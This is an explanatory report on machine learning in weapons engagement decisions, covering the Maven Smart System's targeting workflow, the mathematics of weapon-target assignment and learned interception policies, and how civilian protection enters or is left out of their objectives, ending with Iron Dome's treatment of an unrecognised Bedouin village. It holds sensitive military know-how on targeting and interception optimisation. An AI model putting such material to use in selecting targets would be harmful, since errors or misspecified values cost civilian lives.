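# Machine learning in weapons engagement decisions and the specification of civilian protection

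## What is an engagement decision, and where does machine learning enter it?

An engagement decision is a decision about whether to use a weapon against a particular object or person. The crew of an air-defence battery makes one when it launches an interceptor at an incoming rocket, and a commander makes one when he or she approves or rejects an air strike on a building. Computers have had a part in these decisions since the 1950s, when the US Air Force built a network called SAGE that combined radar tracks and guided fighters towards bombers. For most of that time engineers wrote out every rule the computers followed. Over the past decade armed forces have added machine learning software, which gets its rules from training on data, and in the 2026 war with Iran the United States used such software to help find thousands of targets.

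Whether the software is hand-written or learned, it works toward an objective that someone specified and uses data that someone chose to collect. Civilians affect its output only if they are represented in that objective or data.

### Classifiers, language models and policies

A classifier assigns a label, such as "truck", to an input, such as a patch of video, and gives a score for how well the label fits. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. A large language model is trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and can then summarise documents and answer questions about them. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does or recommends.

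The controller of an office lift follows a policy, a rule that uses the buttons people have pressed and the position of the car to choose whether to go up, go down, open the doors or wait. An engineer can write the policy by hand or have a program learn it through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the engineer writes only a reward function, a numerical score that the policy is trained to maximise, such as minus one point for every second that anyone who has pressed a button spends waiting. The program then tries out moves in a simulated building over thousands of simulated days and gradually shifts the policy towards the moves that scored better.

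The lift may end up with very short waits. It may also shut its doors on anyone who walks slowly, because holding them open loses points and the engineer left slow walkers out of the score. More training won't fix this, because the fault is in the score.

### One interception and one air strike

Suppose a radar picks up a rocket heading for a town. In another case, a drone films a truck parked beside a row of houses, and an armed force suspects that the truck carries rocket launchers. Both cases follow the same steps: detect the object, identify it, judge its threat or value, match a weapon to it, authorise the engagement and assess the result. Manufacturers and armed forces publish what their interception systems do, but rarely how the code does it. For strikes, the best public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, built by the data company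 Palantir.

Detecting the rocket requires no machine learning, because fixed signal-processing rules pick out strong radar echoes and join successive ones into a track. A trained classifier detects the truck. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, computer-vision models find and label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and the user's screen shows a yellow box around each one. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the training set contains millions of labelled images. This is the best-documented use of machine learning in the sequence. Pentagon officials have demonstrated it in public, and Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), the text of a Reuters report, describes the same function.

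Identifying an unguided rocket is fairly easy because little else in the sky has its speed and arc. Aircraft are harder to identify. Air defences send an electronic query to which friendly military aircraft return a coded reply, but an aircraft that doesn't reply might be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Labelling the truck as a truck also shows almost nothing about whether an armed group is using it. Determining that depends on intercepted signals, informants' reports and what the vehicle did last week. CSIS says human analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the machine's labels.

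The next step is to judge threat or value. For the rocket, software fits a ballistic curve to the track, computes where it will land, and compares that point with a protected-area map, which records the places the system has orders to defend and the value given to each. (Israel's Iron Dome, a defence against short-range rockets, is the best-known system that does not intercept rockets that will fall on open ground.) All of this can be done with fixed rules and arithmetic. The truck's value depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and people have traditionally judged it against a list of priorities. A language model has reportedly been used in this step. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas, cites several sources familiar with US operations in Iran, who said that tools such as Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, sifted the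 data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The sources are unnamed, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the yellow boxes.

Matching a weapon to the rocket is a case of weapon-target assignment, the problem of allocating limited weapons to targets for the best expected result. Hand-written optimisation can solve it, and researchers have also trained policies for it in simulation. For the truck, Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other strike assets. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the constraints users compare. CSIS does not say whether engineers wrote the ranking rule or trained it, or whether the ranking accounts for expected harm to civilians. US staffs also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike will do to civilians and civilian objects.

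The two cases differ most in tempo at the authorising stage. A short-range rocket can land less than a minute after launch, so the battery's crew either consents within seconds or has set the system beforehand to fire by itself. In the truck case, a person approves. Lyngaas quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and Newsmax reports that Palantir publicly said much the same about its software. Both have an interest in saying so, but the unnamed sources who said Claude was part of the process also said that the process ends with a commander.

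After the shot, radar shows whether the rocket's track has broken up, and the crew may fire again. After the strike, people watch the drone feed, which can show a burnt-out truck without showing who was in the house behind it.

According to the public record, Maven starts with trained classifiers, and a person gives approval. Unnamed current and former officials say it also uses a language model somewhere between those steps. Neither CSIS nor Reuters describes any part of Maven as a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

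### What happens if the person does nothing

That question separates the degrees of autonomy better than any description of the technology. If the software only proposes targets and has no link to a weapon, inaction means that a suggestion sits on a screen. This is decision support. With human-approved firing, the system has aimed and is ready, but nothing leaves the rail until someone consents. With human-supervised automatic firing, the weapon fires unless someone stops it in time. And an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whether or not anyone is watching. (The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons counts supervised automatic firing as a form of autonomous weapon, since the supervisor's consent is not needed for any single shot. Much public argument about whether such weapons "already exist" comes down to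 this choice of definition.)

Autonomy and machine learning are separate. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, can by itself search, track, fire and assess whether it destroyed the target. It entered US service in 1980, long before modern machine learning. Maven has many learned components but needs a person to order the strike. Whether a system uses a neural network is therefore a poor guide to whether a person makes the decision to fire.

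Sources disagree about where Maven falls on this scale. CSIS writes that a user can order a strike from within the interface, which would make it part of a human-approved firing chain. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) distinguished software that proposes targets for humans to review from a command-and-control platform from which forces do the targeting. The official treated the second as something Maven might become, and called it "a big deal", but Reuters already calls Maven a command-and-control platform.

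US policy leaves room for all of these arrangements. Under the 2023 directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not require a person to approve each shot. Lyngaas reports that the directive remained in effect during the Iran war and notes that "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

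Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the standard text of the three rules that protect civilians from attack. The United States signed the protocol and never ratified it, but accepts the core of these rules as customary law. The rules bind the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and Article 52 has a similar presumption for houses, schools and other places that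 normally serve civilians. A classifier represents doubt as a numerical score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the system marks a detection on the screen, because the treaty doesn't specify one.

The proportionality rule in Article 51 forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test applies to what the attacker expected beforehand, so the number of civilians actually killed does not determine whether the attack was lawful. It also requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Software can forecast deaths, but someone has to judge how many deaths destroying a launcher would justify, either at the time of the attack or earlier, when setting the software's limits.

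Article 57 requires attackers to take practical precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

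If intelligence confirms the launchers, the truck is a lawful target, but the people in the houses are not, and the deaths a commander expects among them count against the strike. Even if the balance favours striking, the commander must ask whether a smaller bomb would do, or whether the truck is about to drive somewhere with fewer people. If children come out into the street after the strike is approved, someone must notice and stop the strike. A ranking by distance and fuel doesn't include any of these considerations.

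The protocol also applies to defenders. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", and Article 58 requires a party to take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under its control. But these articles do not determine which of two rockets a defender should shoot down with its last interceptor.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label drone footage, because cameras were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that mainly puts data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the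 project, which CSIS cites. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

The map also outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware. The no-strike zones are one visible form of civilian protection in the software, which depends on someone having entered the right zones.

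A user moves straight from the map to the strike. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the sequence in March 2026. A few clicks turn an object into a "detection", which goes into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, and the user picks one and acts on it. Stanley said elsewhere that this sequence used to take eight or nine separate systems.

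The effect on speed seems large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's later figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Both target counts come from people who are proud of the system. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not whether the targets were the right ones.

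The language-model functions run through a Palantir product called AIP. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draft courses of action. An unnamed official at the same agency credited the models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed, beyond the gain from computer vision. Scientific American reports that Claude summarised information for the department and could not fire a weapon. That is consistent with the CNN account, but a summary of which vehicles look suspicious can still shape a target list.

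Claude performed these functions until a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026, although a California judge had sided with Anthropic in August over broader federal restrictions. Eight months after the designation, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quoted a department spokesperson saying that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply models on classified networks. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

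On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, but whether it did so is not well documented. A program of record has a dedicated line in the defence budget and in the five-year spending plan. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an instruction. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) described wider Marine Corps licensing from 1 October but did not report that Maven's move to a program of record was complete. Feinberg's memo also gave oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which has since been rebranded as the SIO on President Trump's orders. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) urged the Pentagon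 to share more about the new office with the public, as its predecessor had done.

### Firing and holding fire

The main risk to civilians near a targeted truck comes from firing, while the main risk to civilians in the path of a rocket comes from failing to intercept it. There are exceptions, since an interceptor drops debris and can hit an airliner, and a launcher that survives may fire on another town. Holding fire when in doubt is therefore a sound rule for an attacking system, but in a defensive system it lets a rocket through whenever there is doubt.

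Software for defence and software for attack also account for civilians differently. In defence, civilians are among those the software is meant to protect, but if a neighbourhood is missing from the protected-area map, the software gives it no value and the rocket is allowed to fall there. In attack, expected harm to civilians counts against a proposed strike or limits which strikes the software can propose. If a family is missing from the data, the estimate leaves them out and the strike appears less harmful than it would be.

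## How does a learned policy choose which incoming threats to intercept?

A battery with six interceptors and ten incoming rockets has to choose which rockets to engage, because an interceptor fired at one can't be used against another. Weapon-target assignment is the mathematical form of this problem. Alan Manne brought it into operations research in 1958, according to Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a summary of a dissertation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. A learned policy is a newer way of solving the same problem, and its reward function is usually a version of the weapon-target assignment formula.

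### The static problem

In the static version, all the threats are already in view and the defender fires once. Each threat j has a value V_j, which is the loss if it gets through, and interceptor i destroys threat j with probability p_ij. The variable x_ij is 1 if interceptor i goes to threat j and 0 if it doesn't, and no interceptor can go to more than one threat. The defender wants the assignment that minimises

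$$\sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The product is the probability that every interceptor assigned to threat j misses, because interceptors assigned to other threats contribute a factor of 1. Multiplying this probability by the value gives the expected loss from that threat, and summing over all threats gives the expected loss from the whole raid.

Suppose a battery has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting, and faces two threats, A with value 10 and B with value 4.

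| Interceptors on A | Interceptors on B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 = 0.27 | 4 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 4 × 0.027 = 0.11 | 10.11 |

Firing two shots at A and one at B is best, because a third shot at A would reduce expected loss by only 0.63, while a first shot at B reduces it by 2.8.

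The best plan depends on the ratio between the values, not their size. If B's assigned value were below 0.9, the best plan would put all three interceptors on A and leave B's target undefended. The formula sets no minimum level of protection for anybody.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If the radar's track of A is slightly wrong, both interceptors may miss for the same reason, and the expected loss is then higher than the table shows.

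### Valuing places instead of threats

The static formula attaches value to threats, but a defender usually cares about the places they will hit. The asset-based version gives each place k a value W_k and maximises the expected value that survives:

$$\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in G_k}\Big(1-\pi_j\prod_i(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\Big)$$

Here G_k is the set of threats heading for place k, and π_j is the probability that threat j destroys the place if it gets through. The place survives only if every threat in G_k fails to destroy it.

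The best use of interceptors can depend on how many rockets are heading for each place. Suppose two rockets are heading for a power station worth 10 and one for a clinic worth 6, and any rocket that gets through destroys its target. The battery has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit. Firing one at each rocket heading for the station saves it with probability 0.49, for an expected value of 4.9. Firing both at the rocket heading for the clinic saves it with probability 0.91, for an expected value of 5.46. The best plan therefore leaves the more valuable station undefended, because saving it takes two hits and saving the clinic takes only one.

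For the same raid, the threat-based formula splits the station's value into 5 for each of its rockets and assigns one shot to a station rocket and one to the clinic's. This saves an expected 4.2, less than either plan above, because the other station rocket still destroys the station.

### Shooting again after a look

Real engagements may allow more than one round of firing. Mobility Engineering describes two versions. In the two-stage version, the defender holds back some interceptors for a later wave whose size it can only guess. In shoot-look-shoot, the defender fires, sees which threats survived, and fires again at those.

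In the three-interceptor example, suppose the battery has time to fire two interceptors, see whether they hit, and then fire the third. It fires one at A and one at B. If only one threat survives, it fires the third interceptor at that threat, and if both survive, it fires at A. The expected loss falls from 2.1 to about 1.51 with the same number of interceptors. There is a 49 percent chance that both first shots hit and the third interceptor is not needed.

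### Why exact answers can be slow

Three interceptors can be assigned to two threats in eight ways, few enough to check by hand, but there are 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, ways to assign twenty interceptors to twelve threats. Good solvers rule out most of these without examining them individually, but Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. In practice, this means that no known exact method avoids exponential growth in worst-case running time as the raid gets larger.

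Checking between shots which threats are still flying makes the calculation harder still. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, point out that a complete plan needs an instruction for every set of threats that might remain. There are 2ⁿ such sets for n threats, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty drones. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025), which uses weapon-target assignment as a test case for general optimisation software, puts the time available to the defender at a few seconds.

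Still, the problem isn't always hard. A common shortcut is the greedy rule, which sends each interceptor in turn wherever it reduces expected loss the most. In the three-interceptor example, the first shot is worth 7 at A and 2.8 at B, so it goes to A. The second is worth 2.1 at A and 2.8 at B, so it goes to B. The third is worth 2.1 at A and 0.84 at B, so it goes to A. This gives the best plan in the table without comparing whole plans. If the interceptors are identical and the defender fires only once, the greedy rule always gives the best answer for the static formula. This guarantee no longer holds when interceptors differ, for example because one launcher is well placed against A and another against B.

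*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea where no central computer controls the weapons. Each unit calculates how much its own weapon would add and bids accordingly, and the units then settle conflicting bids by exchanging messages. The method is entirely hand-written. Chen and colleagues also cite work from 2007 and 2025 on exact methods for large static problems. To be worth using, a learned policy therefore has to outperform these methods as well as slow exact solvers.

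### Training a policy to make the assignment

With reinforcement learning, most of the computing happens before a raid, when a program trains a neural network on a very large number of simulated raids. During a real raid, the computer only has to run the trained network on the current situation.

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to the Weapon Assignment Problem in Air Defence* (Mouton, Roodt and le Roux, 2011) describes an early and very small case. One aircraft flies in a straight line towards one defended place at the centre of a 71-by-71 grid, and the policy picks the order in which four missile stations fire, from 24 possible orders. The reward is 3 points if the first station to fire destroys the aircraft, 0 if a later one does, −1 if all four miss, and −5 if the aircraft reaches its target.

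The researchers already knew that the right answer was to fire the nearest station first. With the shorter of two firing ranges, a method that learns from the total score of whole simulated raids had an error rate of 0.258 percent, compared with 4.483 percent for Q-learning, which updates its estimates after every step. Both did worse at the longer range. The 2011 results showed that a program could learn this rule, but the researchers could have written it in one line, so the experiment was a reasonable check on the method but not yet a reason to use it.

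*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) gives a better picture of what training can achieve, although it studies attack. For every pairing of a missile and a target, the network receives whether the missile can reach the target, how long it would take, and the target's apparent value. It then outputs a score for each pairing. During training, the program converts the scores to probabilities and samples from them, so it sometimes tries lower-scoring pairings. After training, it assigns each missile its highest-scoring target.

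Across 30,000 simulated strikes, this policy reached 92 percent of the median value that a conventional solver achieved. The policy took about 1.5 milliseconds, while the solver averaged about two seconds and in one case needed more than a minute. This difference matters because the final phase of the simulated strike lasts only 8 to 16 seconds. The solver also ran out of memory on problems larger than 20 missiles and 12 targets. But it was a free general-purpose package, and a solver built for this problem might have narrowed the gap.

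### Fifty drones and four effectors

In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) uses the same training algorithm as Gaudet and colleagues, but for defence. Fifty explosive drones cross a simulated space 200 metres square and 50 metres high. Four effectors (a general word for guns, interceptors and directed-energy weapons) defend three circular zones, with values of 2, 5 and 10. Each effector needs time to swing towards a new drone and half a second to recharge after firing.

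The drones differ in speed, size and explosive power, and the sensors are imperfect. For example, the sensors correctly identify a medium charge only 40 percent of the time. At each decision step, the policy receives each drone's estimated position and charge, several of its recent positions, and each effector's direction and readiness. It then picks one drone for each effector.

The reward is zero at any step when no drone hits a zone. Otherwise it is

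$$r = -\sum_{d} e_d \, v_{z(d)}$$

where the sum runs over the drones that hit a zone at that step, e_d is the drone's explosive power, and v is the value of the zone it hits. Palmas divides this by the most damage the raid could have done, so the total for a raid lies between −1 and 0. With equal charges, one hit on the zone valued 10 costs as much as five on the zone valued 2. A drone that lands between the zones costs nothing.

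Training took 80 million simulated steps. Palmas blocked choices that could never be useful, such as aiming at a drone that was already destroyed, and the policy then learned about ten times faster.

The test consisted of 500 simulated raids, 100 under each of five random seeds. The learned policy allowed an average of 40.70 percent of the maximum possible damage, about 22 percent less than the 52.14 percent allowed by a hand-written rule. Effectors were locked onto a drone 67 percent of the time under the learned policy and 53 percent under the rule. Choosing drones at random did worse than both.

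### How far the drone result goes

The hand-written rule used less information than the learned policy. It divided a drone's distance from each zone by that zone's value and radius, added the three results, and adjusted the total for the drone's charge. Distances to large or valuable zones therefore counted for less in the sum, and the distance to the small zone valued 2 counted for most. The published formula has no term for the drone's speed or heading, or for the direction an effector is pointing. The policy could infer speed and heading from the drone's recent positions, and it received the effectors' angles directly. Part of the 11-percentage-point gap may therefore come from better information rather than from learning.

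Apart from random choice, the comparison includes only one rule. Palmas names others in real use, including one that greedily minimises expected loss using each threat's distance to impact, which would have been a harder test.

The 500 raids were also quite alike. The number of drones and the locations, sizes and values of the zones stayed fixed, and only the drones' features, starting points, paths and aim points varied. Palmas writes that the policy adapts to different attack densities and layouts without retraining, but the reported test changed neither. Because the drones followed paths fixed in advance, the simulation can't show how the policy would perform against an enemy who saw which drones drew fire and planned the next raid differently.

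Every object in the simulation is a hostile drone. It includes no airliners, friendly aircraft or birds, so the policy cannot mistake one of them for a threat, and average damage does not measure how often it would shoot at the wrong thing. The policy has not had a field trial, which Palmas lists as future work.

Palmas describes the policy as decision support, with a person approving or changing its list, but the policy acted alone in the 500 raids. A drone flying straight at 20 metres per second would reach the nearest zones in six or seven seconds, so a person reviewing fifty drones would have little time to change the list.

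The result supports only the claim that training produced a better policy than one particular rule in one small simulated raid. Palmas has published the code, so anyone can compare the policy with a stronger rule in the same simulation.

### Do learned policies beat good simple rules?

Learned policies don't always outperform hand-designed rules, and when they do, the margin depends on the rule. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement*, Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues (2025) sent two waves of interceptors at a group of targets. The second wave flew towards intermediate points from which it could still divert to any targets the first wave had missed. They trained a policy to choose those points and also designed a greedy rule that maximised each interceptor's contribution to the intercept probabilities. The learned policy performed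 "slightly" better, and they concluded that the greedy rule approximated it well.

The simple rule that Gaudet and colleagues used for comparison reached only 62 percent of their solver's value. But the rule didn't use time to target, which affects whether a missile survives and which their policy received. Together with Palmas's result, this suggests that a learned policy outperforms a simple rule by a wide margin mostly when the policy has information that the rule lacks. Three studies with different simulations aren't enough to be sure of that.

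Chen and colleagues, from the Naval Postgraduate School and Berkeley, use proofs to argue for simple rules. In their model, the defender fires a fixed number of interceptors each round and learns which threats survived only when the round ends. If all threats are equally hard to hit, spreading the interceptors evenly over the survivors is optimal. If threats differ, the best plan can be counterintuitive. For example, suppose the defender has three interceptors per round for three rounds, and the threats survive a single shot with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The best first round fires two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, because it can be left for a later round.

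Greedy rules that take difficulty into account came close to the optimum in experiments, although those that computed the exact optimum had only two rounds and at most seven threats. One of these rules is proven to achieve at least about 63 percent of the best possible result when the objective is to waste as few shots as possible. However, the model has no geometry, so no launcher has to turn and any interceptor can reach any threat. Palmas's effectors lose much of their time turning, and a learned policy may help most with that.

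Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, also use no learning. Their method ranks attacking drones by how soon they could breach the protected zone and how uncertain the sensors are, and it limits how often defenders switch targets. They prove that a first capture follows the first detection within a finite time, though that time may be too long to save the zone. Palmas, by contrast, reports simulated averages and offers no proof.

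Much of the recent work on learned policies is about handling larger problems. Older solvers have to start again whenever a new threat appears or a launcher drops out. Woo, in *Artificial intelligence in combat decision making*, counts this among the reasons for using graph neural networks, which represent weapons and threats as linked points. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train several policies together in *Optimization of Multi-Platform Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) uses the type of network behind most language models and claims to outperform selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact algorithm that runs to completion finds an optimal solution, so the advantage over exact algorithms on the same problem presumably lies in speed, or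 in cases where the solver had to stop early.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets without training it for the task. The prompt lists distances, closing speeds, the time until each target reaches its asset, threat levels and asset priorities. Ordinary code checks the model's list of pairings, and a conventional solver takes over if the model keeps returning faulty lists.

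In one simulated scenario with ten interceptors, ten targets and three assets, the system stopped every target, and conventional algorithms did about as well. Each query took one to two seconds. This result is weak evidence that the language model helped. The published procedure starts from a conventional algorithm's assignment, and the prompt tells the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better, so a model that changed nothing might also have done well.

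Autenrieb and Ostermann count it as an advantage that nobody has to set numerical weights for distance, urgency and priority. The language model still has to trade these off against each other, but nobody can look up how it does so. They also say the system is easier to interpret because the model can add a short explanation. The sample response printed in their paper weakens this claim, because its explanation describes reassigning two interceptors when the assignment is identical to the previous one.

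### Where civilians appear in the objective

| Work | What counts towards the objective | Where civilians could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | An early kill, four misses, loss of the defended place | Only if the defended place is civilian |
| Gaudet and colleagues | Value of targets destroyed in an attack | Nowhere |
| Palmas | Explosive power times value of the zone hit | Zone values |
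| Merkulov and colleagues | Number of targets intercepted | Nowhere |
| Wang and colleagues | Expected threat value, resources used | Threat values |
| Autenrieb and Ostermann | No formula; the prompt lists urgency, threat level and asset priority | Asset priorities |
| Chen and colleagues | Time to clear the raid, chance of clearing it by a deadline, shots not wasted | Nowhere |
| Mammadov and colleagues | Value of surviving targets, cost of weapons | Target values |

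None of these objectives has a separate term for civilians. Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but their objective contains only the two quantities in the table, so an interception scores the same whether its debris falls on a school or in the sea.

A policy can still protect civilians if the areas where they live are given high values. In Palmas's simulation, training will favour policies that defend a residential district valued at 10, but the policy may learn to let drones through to one valued at 2. Palmas lists a focus on "sacrificial zones" among the policy's strengths. The paper reports total damage but not damage by zone, so a reader can't tell whether the lower average came at the expense of the zone valued at 2. Autenrieb and Ostermann's examples of assets are air bases and command sites. It is up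 to the people who draw up the protected-area map to decide who sets such values and how.

Several of these models also leave out the option to hold fire. Palmas's policy must pick a drone for every effector at every step. Autenrieb and Ostermann's prompt requires every interceptor to take exactly one target, and Chen and colleagues require the defender to use its full capacity each round. Mammadov and colleagues' model allows a weapon to stay unused, but only when firing it would cost more than it gains. Since the models treat every track as hostile, none needs a way to hold fire when the target might be an airliner.

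Of these works, only the 2011 study by Mouton and colleagues has a rule that holds fire to protect people. If the aircraft is directly above one of the missile stations, no station may fire, because the shot could injure or kill the soldiers operating the missiles. The simulation blocks the shot rather than imposing a penalty that a kill could outweigh.

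## Who counts as protected when a defence system ranks threats?

Someone in the armed forces must set the values in a protected-area map before a raid begins. Iron Dome is the best public example of how such a map works, because in 2014 the Israeli army confirmed that it had classed an inhabited village as an open area.

### Predicting where a rocket will land

Iron Dome estimates where a rocket will land, and the decision to intercept depends on whether a hit there is likely to cause damage, such as whether the area is open or populated, according to *The Threat to Israel's Civilian Population and Israel's Civil Defence Measures*, an Israeli government paper on the 2014 war in Gaza. No public source shows that Iron Dome uses a learned policy to make this decision. A learned policy would need the same map of open and populated areas, and any errors in the map would carry over into its decisions.

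People also take part in these decisions. In July 2014, the officer at the battery decided not to intercept a rocket that landed a mile outside the perimeter fence of Ben-Gurion Airport. Oren (2014) reported this in *Israel Chose Not to Intercept the Rocket that Landed Outside Ben-Gurion Airport*, citing a letter by the head of Israel's civil aviation authority.

Holding fire is common. According to army figures in Naharnet's *Amnesty Says Palestinian Rockets Killed More Gazans in 2014 War*, 4,394 rockets and mortar rounds crossed into Israel during the 2014 war, and Iron Dome intercepted 735, or 17 percent. The rest include failed interceptions, so not all were deliberately let through. Amnesty International's *Unlawful and deadly* (2015) cites a press count of about 224 that hit residential areas. Most of the rockets that got through therefore seem to have landed where the army expected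 little harm, although that count depends on which places were classed as residential.

The impact point is only an estimate. Hilla Haddad Chmelnik, a former member of Iron Dome's development team, told Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, that the warning area for an Iranian missile starts out wide and shrinks as the missile approaches. In the assignment formula, the natural way to handle this uncertainty is to make a threat's value an average over the places it might hit:

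$$V_j = \sum_k q_{jk} W_k$$

Here q_jk is the probability that threat j lands on place k, and W_k is the loss if it does. A rocket with a 20 percent chance of hitting a street worth 10, and an 80 percent chance of hitting a field marked as empty, has a value of 2. The rocket's value is still 2 if the field contains houses that nobody entered on the map.

### A village valued at zero

In the earlier example, threat A had value 10, threat B had value 4, and the best plan for the three interceptors was to fire two at A and one at B. Now suppose B is heading for a village, worth 4, that the map marks as open ground.

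| Map | Interceptors on A | Interceptors on B | Loss the system reports | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village valued at 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Village valued at 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.27 |

The system puts all three interceptors on A, because even a third shot there slightly reduces the reported loss, while a shot at B doesn't reduce it at all. The system reports an expected loss of 0.27, but the true figure is 4.27, so anyone who compared the two maps by their reported losses would choose the wrong one.

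Neither a better solver nor more training corrects this error. Buying more interceptors doesn't help the village either, because a fourth or fifth one would also go to A or stay on the launcher. People can detect the error only by comparing the map with where people live.

A small positive value may be no better than zero. As before, any value below 0.9 gives the same plan. At 0.5, the village gets its first interceptor only when the battery has four to fire. Officials could truthfully say that the village is inside the protected area, even though it would go undefended whenever interceptors were scarce.

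### Awajan and Qasr al-Sir, July 2014

The Negev desert in southern Israel contains dozens of Bedouin villages that the state does not recognise. Some are older than the state, and others grew out of forced resettlement in the 1950s. Their residents are Israeli citizens, but without approved plans they can't get building permits, and many live in shacks of wood or corrugated metal. According to Amnesty International, more than 70,000 people lived in unrecognised villages in 2014, and about 100,000 lived in recognised and unrecognised Bedouin villages combined.

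On 14 July 2014 a rocket from Gaza wounded two sisters, aged 13 and 11, in the unrecognised village of Awajan. The Israeli army then confirmed that it defined Awajan as an "open area". Amnesty International traces this statement to a report by Jack Khoury, Shirly Seidler and Gili Cohen in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on 16 July. According to *Israel's Iron Dome doesn't cover Bedouins*, an article on the strongly pro-Palestinian site The Electronic Intifada, the army also told Haaretz that it deployed Iron Dome first to defend "strategic" facilities, such as air bases and energy plants, and then according to population density. The army said "small and isolated settlements" had lower priority.

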